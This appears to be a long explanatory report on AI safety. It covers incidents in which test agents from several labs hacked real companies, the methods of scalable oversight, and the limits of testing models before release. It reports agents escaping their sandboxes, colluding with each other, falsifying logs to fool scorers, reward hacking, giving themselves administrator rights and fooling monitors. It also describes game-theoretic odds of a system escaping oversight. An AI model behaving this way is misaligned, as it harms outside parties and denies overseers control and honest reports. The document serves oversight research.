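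In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models had written. Its researchers had since replayed the incidents by restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, changing what it saw, and watching what it did next.

Mythos 5 had the worst results. During the incident, it treated about 1 percent of the evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. When the researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies one piece at a time, the copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. In one replay, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted against the target in about 45 percent of runs either way. It abandoned its original route only when it read a message stating explicitly that the system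 was live. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after three more steps.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. A notice denying permission cut the rate at which it touched the company's system from 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it was partly luck. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Yet when researchers let it report, without a penalty, that the task was broken, it always gave up soon after losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command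 did not work.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. So far, most of the evidence on causes comes from the company, though its second account was much less flattering than its first.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access for that test, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain every case.

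Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies before any of this became public, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

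### Bad security, recklessness or bad training?

Many security specialists would see little new in these incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. The Anthropic cases fit this argument well. The models got out through an open connection and used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

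The OpenAI case fits less well. Better practice would have helped, since many agents shared one set of login details and staff let the test continue after an alarm. But the agents also found flaws in the shared service that its makers did not know about, so no checklist of known weaknesses would have included them. Poor containment also explains how the agents could leave, but not why they carried on once they had evidence that they were somewhere they should not be.

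Recklessness explains more of this behavior. Anthropic defines it as being willing to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm, and it found no sign that any of its four models was pursuing a goal other than finishing the exercise. The OpenAI agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. They tried hard to falsify the records of their own actions, but METR found that they did so to fool an automatic scorer and very rarely considered deceiving people. That counts against the more alarming idea that they were plotting to escape human control.

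However, the pursuit of a score doesn't explain some of what the OpenAI agents did. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Nobody had told these agents to form a group or make sacrifices for it. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training that rewarded models for cooperating through an official tool, and then carried over to channels the company had never approved.

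OpenAI also found that training had directly rewarded some of the misconduct, as in the boat race. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. The company reviewed past records and found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased during one of those runs, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication.

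The evidence from Anthropic is weaker on this point. Its researchers found biased reasoning in training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and they could not identify a single cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

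These explanations are compatible. Poor security let the agents reach real systems, where they acted recklessly. At OpenAI, the best explanation for this recklessness is that training rewarded it. "Unintended goals" is a fair name for this if it means learned habits, such as passing by any means or helping other agents. Nothing in the records shows a model with a lasting ambition of its own. But OpenAI had not meant to teach these habits, and it recognised how far they had developed only after they had harmed another company.

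### Why a check at release comes too late

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, so a law requiring every model to pass an outside test before release would not have applied to it. The same is true of Anthropic's internal research model. The organisations these models broke into were not customers and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

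So internal use needs its own check, at least for models that can act on a computer and are good at breaking into other computers. Judging from the incidents, somebody should confirm before a test begins that the isolation works, including any shared service the agents can reach. People should watch the agents during the test, and an alarm like the one on June 27 should stop the run until somebody has understood it. Developers should also have to tell outsiders whose systems an agent may have entered. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Some proposed laws would cover internal use.

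Moving the whole release decision before testing would be a mistake, because developers run these tests to find out what a model can do and could never begin if they first had to prove it safe. They can still choose their precautions for the most dangerous abilities the model might plausibly have, just as a laboratory contains an unknown virus before learning how deadly it is. Both companies now say they are strengthening their test environments and monitoring, though they announced these changes after the harm had happened.

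The case for an early check is even stronger for a beyond-human system in computer security. An agent that knows more about breaking into systems than the people who built its sandbox may find a way out that they could not have known to look for. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

### Would ordinary use be different?

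The people running the hacking tests told the models to attack something, gave some of them an impossible target, let them work for hours or days, and removed the usual safeguards. A model that breaks into companies under those conditions will not necessarily do so while helping someone with their taxes. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

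When OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. OpenAI also tested a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, on existing records, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in them. These effects are large, but OpenAI measured them after the fact, on a kind of attack it already understood. Monitors can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors checked the reasoning of Mythos 5, treated the claim that everything was a simulation as true, and raised no alarm.

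Anthropic also searched about 481 million records, mostly from outside cybersecurity tests, and found no other incident as serious as the four. This is reassuring, since it suggests that such incidents are rare. But it doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it has the opportunity, because in a great many of the runs searched, the model had no way to reach an outside system.

The strongest evidence that the problem is not limited to tests of hacking ability comes from OpenAI's training records, which describe two agents that turned to hacking though nobody had asked them to. In May, an agent was told to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the online files it needed. It tried to break through an internal service to reach the internet, and failed. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It gave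 itself administrator rights over the computer and changed the time that way.

Customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing that a file is missing or a password has expired. OpenAI found that the longer it let its agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. That matters for the long-running agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build. Product safeguards reduce the danger, but people who run open-weight models can leave them out.

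## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more text than they could read, so they used an AI model to analyse it. The work of an AI that surpasses human knowledge would be harder to check, because experts could read every word and still not know whether it was right. People can now confirm mathematical results that nobody yet understands. This isn't possible in most other fields, where researchers have been looking for other ways to check work since at least 2016.

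### Why mathematics is the easy case

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Each step is so small that a simple program, called the kernel in the Lean language, can check whether it follows the rules. Similarly, someone who knows only how the pieces move can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's chess game was legal, without understanding the strategy.

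Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 as Lean code alone, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Nobody could have read that overnight, yet the certificate came the next day. It followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean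 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match.
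- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no unproved assumptions. On November 25, a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels also accepted this version, in a five-hour run.

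These checks guarantee that the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the checking software and the computers running it worked properly. The guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so even a model trying to deceive people could not get an invalid proof past a correct checker.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that this required two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that the copy of nanoda was a week out of date. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

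Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down when the first one does. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Within days, a cybersecurity model from OpenAI found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

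Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker with its own proof that it cannot accept a false result. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under heavy human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A checker by Claude therefore helped to certify a proof by Claude. That would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's proof, and other programmers had written other checkers. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

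### What the proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, but the software accepts the statement as well-formed.

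For the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisations, a person has to read about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains them clause by clause and describes a gap in the first version. The hypothesis is about where a certain function, ζ(s), equals zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library assigns one. The first formal statement did not exclude that point, and it would have been trivially false if the assigned value had been zero. The value is about −0.977, so the gap did no harm, but two mathematicians had to point it out. The corrected statement was in Lean's library before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to suit the proof.

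Other statements are much harder to read. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at a large batch of mathematics that OpenAI published in October. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

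Checking a proof doesn't explain it, either. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. His 265-page draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler assumptions and does not yet prove any of them outright. Mathematicians may need years to understand the proof, but they can rely on the theorem in the meantime.

### Work that no program can check

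Most of the work people want from an AI that surpasses human knowledge has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. An economic policy may take ten years to show its effects, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without it. An experiment gives an answer, but somebody first has to decide whether it is safe to run. Tests in a long software project cover only the situations somebody thought of.

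For software, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people stop trying to judge every change. They would instead approve a much smaller set of decisions and "contracts", which set out what each part of the program must do, and automatic checks would compare each change with them. The paper offers this as an opinion. One weakness of the proposal is that the contracts have to include everything people care about.

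Scalable oversight addresses the harder case, where nobody can write such a contract. Its three main methods are debate, training a strong model with weak supervision, and giving human judges AI assistants.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks one, and training rewards the winner. The judge is supposed to need much less knowledge than the debaters because each debater is more likely to win by exposing the other's errors.

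Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of two AI systems debating a large piece of code. One system writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on an outside library. In the end, they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

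The 2018 paper proved that such debates could let a limited judge settle very complex questions, but it assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious problem that arises with real debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide a mistake among them. The honest debater may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it, and so have nothing to show the judge. These "obfuscated arguments" arose in experiments without anyone having designed them.

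The first repair, from 2024, made debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. This blocks the trick but gives up much of the benefit, since the point of debate was to avoid writing and reading everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different repair, in which the debaters, Alice and Bob, have different jobs:

1. Alice gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
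2. Bob does not have to find a flaw. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until the question is simple enough for a person to answer.

If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give her claims low probabilities and she can't show that he is being unreasonable. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does.

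The method also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If Bob gives each step a seemingly generous probability of 99 percent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The method therefore requires arguments to be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't change the conclusion much. Several independent tests of a program can form a stable argument, but a long chain of delicate reasoning often can't. Rejecting a correct but unstable argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it might rule out some of a beyond-human system's best work.

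An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, which three additional authors found and fixed. The proof also assumes that human answers to the simplest questions are correct.

Experiments with debate gave mixed results before 2025. Short debates didn't help judges in 2022. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't, but a 2024 comparison found no consistent benefit without that advantage.

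Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent experiment with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, with three turns each. The human judges picked the correct answer from two options 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it.

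That is a real gain, but random guessing would have been right half the time. The best method with several judges, a weighted vote, reached 65.3 percent. Debate also raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but seemed to lower that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. This difference matters because a developer training a model on millions of debates would need AI judges. Experts already knew all the answers, so the study measured whether debate helps laypeople catch up with experts. Researchers can't run the same study on questions that no expert can answer, because nobody could mark the results.

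Carro and colleagues describe two other results from 2026 on using debate in training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The other gave the first evidence that training by debate leads to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate is promising, but a strong system could exploit a judge with predictable biases, as it could any other imperfect reward.

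### Weak teachers and AI assistants

A second method accepts that the teacher will make mistakes and relies on the student to see past them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in the place of the human. The small model answered a set of questions, with some errors, and they trained a larger model on those answers. They then compared it with a copy of the larger model that had trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

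share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scored 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct answers 90, the student would have closed half the gap between the teacher and the copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the result by saying that the student did better than its teacher but did not reach its full ability under simple training.

A student can outdo its teacher because earlier training has already given it much of the knowledge it needs. The teacher's answers mostly show it which task to do, and scattered mistakes in them are hard to imitate. Systematic mistakes are easier to learn, so if human raters always prefer a confident answer, a strong student can learn to sound confident. In a field beyond human knowledge, developers would have no correct answers to calculate the ceiling from, so they couldn't tell how much of the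 gap the student had closed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) combines this approach with debate to improve the rewards that a weak judge gives.

A third method gives the human judge an AI assistant that looks for flaws. A person who could not have found a mistake may recognise it once the assistant points it out. But the same paper cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics and also produce work that is harder to criticise, so the two effects may cancel out. An assistant can also share the blind spots of the system it is checking, as happened when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted the claim that Mythos 5 was in a simulation. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests using a different model as the checker, which makes shared errors and secret cooperation less likely. Researchers have shown that AI agents can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking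 text.

Developers already use AI to oversee other AI, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading company using formal methods for this, such as debate, in production. It also finds no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap if AI makes good checking easier to provide, or widen it if the work grows faster than the checking.

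### Can a weaker overseer beat a stronger system?

Chess players use Elo ratings to predict who will win, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to oversight. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to escape oversight the Houdini. If their ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

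When the Houdini is 400 points stronger, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent. The chance is about 24 percent when the gap is 200 points and about 1 percent when it is 800.

If oversight were a chess match, those numbers would make it nearly hopeless. But chess gives both players the same pieces and the same goal, whereas the designers of an oversight system can choose rules that favour the overseer. A bank guard does not have to be cleverer than the thieves if the vault is good enough. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model separate ratings for playing Guard and for playing Houdini in each game, and measured how these changed with the model's general ability. They used four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

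| Game | What the Guard has to do | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed at random would get 50 percent, so the much higher figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. It is more useful to compare whom extra ability helps in each game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not much better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped attackers more than defenders because attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

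The calculated rates already account for a strategy that many researchers hope will work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If a 400-point gap in general ability is also a 400-point gap in the game, two steps of 200 points have a 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 percent, chance of success, compared with 9 percent for a single step. If the rules also give the Guard a 400-point advantage, a single step has a 50 percent chance and two steps have about 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 percent. Adding steps therefore helps when the rules favour the overseer, but otherwise it can lower the chance of success.

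Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI and one failure is permanent. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent each time, the probability that people still have control falls to about one half after 69 generations, or after only seven if the chance is 10 percent.

These figures are not forecasts. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and they acted deceptively on the researchers' instructions. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by people's votes on chatbot answers, extended straight-line trends beyond their data, and assumed that success at one step did not affect the next. Outside the study, attackers could hide faults across many files, and overseers could isolate a system or take longer to examine it. The study's main contribution is a way for developers to measure whether a method of oversight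 favours the overseer before they rely on it.

### Measuring ability above the human level

Overseers also want to know how far a system surpasses people. An ordinary exam can't measure this once the system gets every question right, and people can't easily write harder questions if they can't answer them. Overseers could use unsolved problems instead, but nobody knows how hard such a problem is until somebody solves it. Matches between systems show which is better at the task they compete in, but not how far either surpasses people at anything else.

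Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, avoids this problem by starting with the answer. An examiner chooses a rule, uses it to produce a sequence, and asks the model to continue the sequence from its first part. One of his simple examples begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the rule is to go round the Mediterranean. However complicated the rule is, the examiner still knows the answer, because producing a sequence from a rule is much easier than finding the rule from the sequence.

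The test measures difficulty in bits:

difficulty = (bits needed to describe the rule, given the sequence so far) + log₂(steps needed to carry it out)

A fixed language model determines the first part. The less likely a description is under the model, the more bits it needs. The second part makes a rule harder the longer it takes to apply. Each extra bit doubles the work for a solver that tries possible rules in order of total bits, from fewest to most.

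The examiner must also make sure that only one answer is reasonable. The sequence "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. The test excludes this sequence because both rules are about equally simple.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models. Small models, with about 14 billion parameters, could check even very hard questions. Models scored lower on harder questions (a correlation of −0.79), and those that did well on the test also tended to score well on an established index of general capability (+0.76). The test could produce certified questions up to about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model he tried.

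This shows that a weaker examiner can write and mark questions that a stronger system fails, but not how well the scale will work at levels no model has reached. The measured difficulty is only an upper limit, because a cleverer solver might find a simpler rule that the examiner missed. Finding patterns in sequences is also a narrow skill, so a high score would not show whether a model can design a virus or plan a fraud. And a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose.

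### What people can check now

*Mathematics* is the field best suited to this kind of checking. If people can read and agree on a formal statement, they can accept a proof of it from a system they don't trust at all. They should still handle the files carefully, because AI-written code could attack the computer that runs it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked an exported copy of the Riemann proof that could not run commands.

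People can partly check *software*. They can prove that a program meets a precise description, and con-leche shows that AI can now write such proofs for a useful program, but few large programs have a complete description to check against. In *computer security*, a team can confirm that an attack works by running it on a test system, but a system that withstands every known attack may still be unsafe, as HAWK's two years of expert review showed.

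In the natural sciences, other laboratories can check a claim about what happened by repeating the experiment and measuring the result. They can check a new material in days, but a drug's long-term effects take years to appear. Repetition helps much less with a proposal for an experiment that nobody has tried, because people have to judge its dangers before they have any results.

*Policy and strategy* are the hardest to check. People can verify a plan's facts, sources and arithmetic, and a debate may show them where it is weak, but they cannot verify a prediction about how a society will respond. Even on questions with known answers, human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were wrong about 42 percent of the time after a debate.

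AI safety research includes all these kinds of work. An AI that surpasses human knowledge could give its developers a theorem about oversight that they can check in an afternoon. It could also recommend that they trust its successor, and they would have no way to check that recommendation.

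## How much can tests before release show?

People who cannot check all of a system's work can still test the system before releasing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk levels that they judge partly by such tests. Capability evaluations measure what a system can do, and behaviour evaluations measure what it does when it has a choice. In both kinds of test, a worrying result is easier to interpret than a reassuring one.

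### Tests of what a system can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give a system a task and record whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the abilities of more than 30 leading systems in areas including computer security, chemistry and biology. One of its tests is a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

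Three successes are enough to show that the model can take over a network of this kind, but failures are harder to interpret. If the model's true success rate is 30 percent and AISI had stopped after three attempts, AISI would have had about a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Evaluators can also underestimate a system by giving it too little time, unsuitable tools or poor instructions, or by leaving on safeguards that make it refuse. After a release, users try approaches the evaluators never thought of, and programmers build better tools around the same model. Recording partial progress therefore helps. Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model on AISI's test, never finished it but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6's average gave more warning of what the next model would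 do than its failure to finish did.

When a system fails a capability test, its developer learns only that it did not do the task with the tools, time and instructions it had, and can't rule out that someone will later get it to succeed. Failures are even harder to interpret for a system that surpasses human knowledge. If it fails to break a cipher, for example, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the cipher is too strong for any system to break.

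### Tests of how a system behaves

A system that could do great harm may still be safe if it reliably avoids doing it. Behaviour evaluations put the system in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage.

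This is evidence about what four models did in a set of simulated projects. To conclude that the models would not sabotage a real project, a developer must also assume that the researchers ran enough trials to catch rare behaviour and could recognise sabotage, that the simulations resembled real work, and that the models acted as they would have if they had been sure nobody was testing them.

### What a clean record rules out

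The number of trials is the easiest of these to analyse. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a single failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a fluke with only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

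p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people used the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests could not rule out 300,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

How much 300,000 failures matter depends on what happens next. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for judging AI systems that still awaits testing in practice, breaks the expected loss from each use into three factors:

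expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The 3/n rule limits only the first factor, the failure rate. If the failure is a rude reply, the harm per failure is tiny and 10,000 trials may be plenty. But if the failure is usable help with a biological weapon, even one in a billion uses could be too many, and no practical number of trials could establish a rate that low.

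The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. AISI used an automatic monitor to study how often models cheat in its tests. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed, and therefore treats its counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. For a beyond-human system, people may not know what share of failures the monitor catches.

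### When trials are not independent

Ten thousand trials may provide much less information if many of them repeat the same scenario. If evaluators write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they have in effect run 100 trials. The bound is then 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

Distribution shift is a worse problem, because the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a new tool or permission invalidates the results that no longer apply. That would keep developers from relying on outdated tests, but it would not provide tests for new science.

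Copies of a model also tend to fail together, because they share internal values. A company might have a thousand agents running its computers, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If their failures were independent, the chance that all thousand would fail on the same day would be practically zero. If anything that made one fail made them all fail, the chance would be 3 in 10,000 each day, or about 10 percent over a year. The average number of failures is the same either way, but a company can recover from scattered failures much more easily than from losing every agent at once.

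Agents that communicate can also change one another's behaviour, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. Testing each agent alone would not have exposed it to the others' messages, however many times OpenAI repeated the test.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Since nobody can run three billion trials, researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. It may usually refuse a dangerous request but comply one time in a thousand. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. It measures how close the model comes to failing, even if no failure occurs during the test.

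Their method turns each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a and b are constants the researchers fit to the ten highest scores. The formula implies the top score rises by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the top score is −1.5 among 100 requests and −1.2 among 1,000, the method predicts −0.9 among 10,000 and −0.6 among 100,000. A score of −1.2 means the model complies with the worst of 1,000 requests about 4 percent of the time, and a score of −0.6 means it would comply with the worst of 100,000 about 16 percent of the time.

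Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and about a third were too low. They also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although a model's answers may differ from its actions.

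An estimate that is off by a factor of ten can still distinguish a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem. But the largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test, and real use can be far larger. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones and left the effect of distribution shift to future work.

Later research has shown how much depends on that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) worded 309 questions in 25 ways each and used 30 percent of the results to predict the risk in the rest. The predictions were reliable, but both sets of results came from the same pool. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones's method to real messages that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model would begin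 its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example they picked to illustrate a large error, the true figure was about 60 times the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that forecasts come out too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. No forecasting method can correct this if a model's results on common inputs reveal little about its results on rare ones. They therefore changed the model, training it so that its worst failures would follow the predicted line. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two small experiments, a game in which a model guards a password and a simple maze with traps. The improvement on the toxic messages was smaller, typically a factor of about three.

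Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten makes a model write too much, and one in ten of those makes it write far too much, then about one prompt in a hundred makes it write far too much. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate the probability of overlong answers with as few as 200 trials. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often overlong answers occur in real use.

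All these methods require a score for how close each answer came to causing harm. Researchers can score offensive words, excessive length and known poisons, but not a kind of harm nobody has thought of. Forecasting is therefore least useful for the discoveries that would make a beyond-human system most valuable.

### When the system recognises a test

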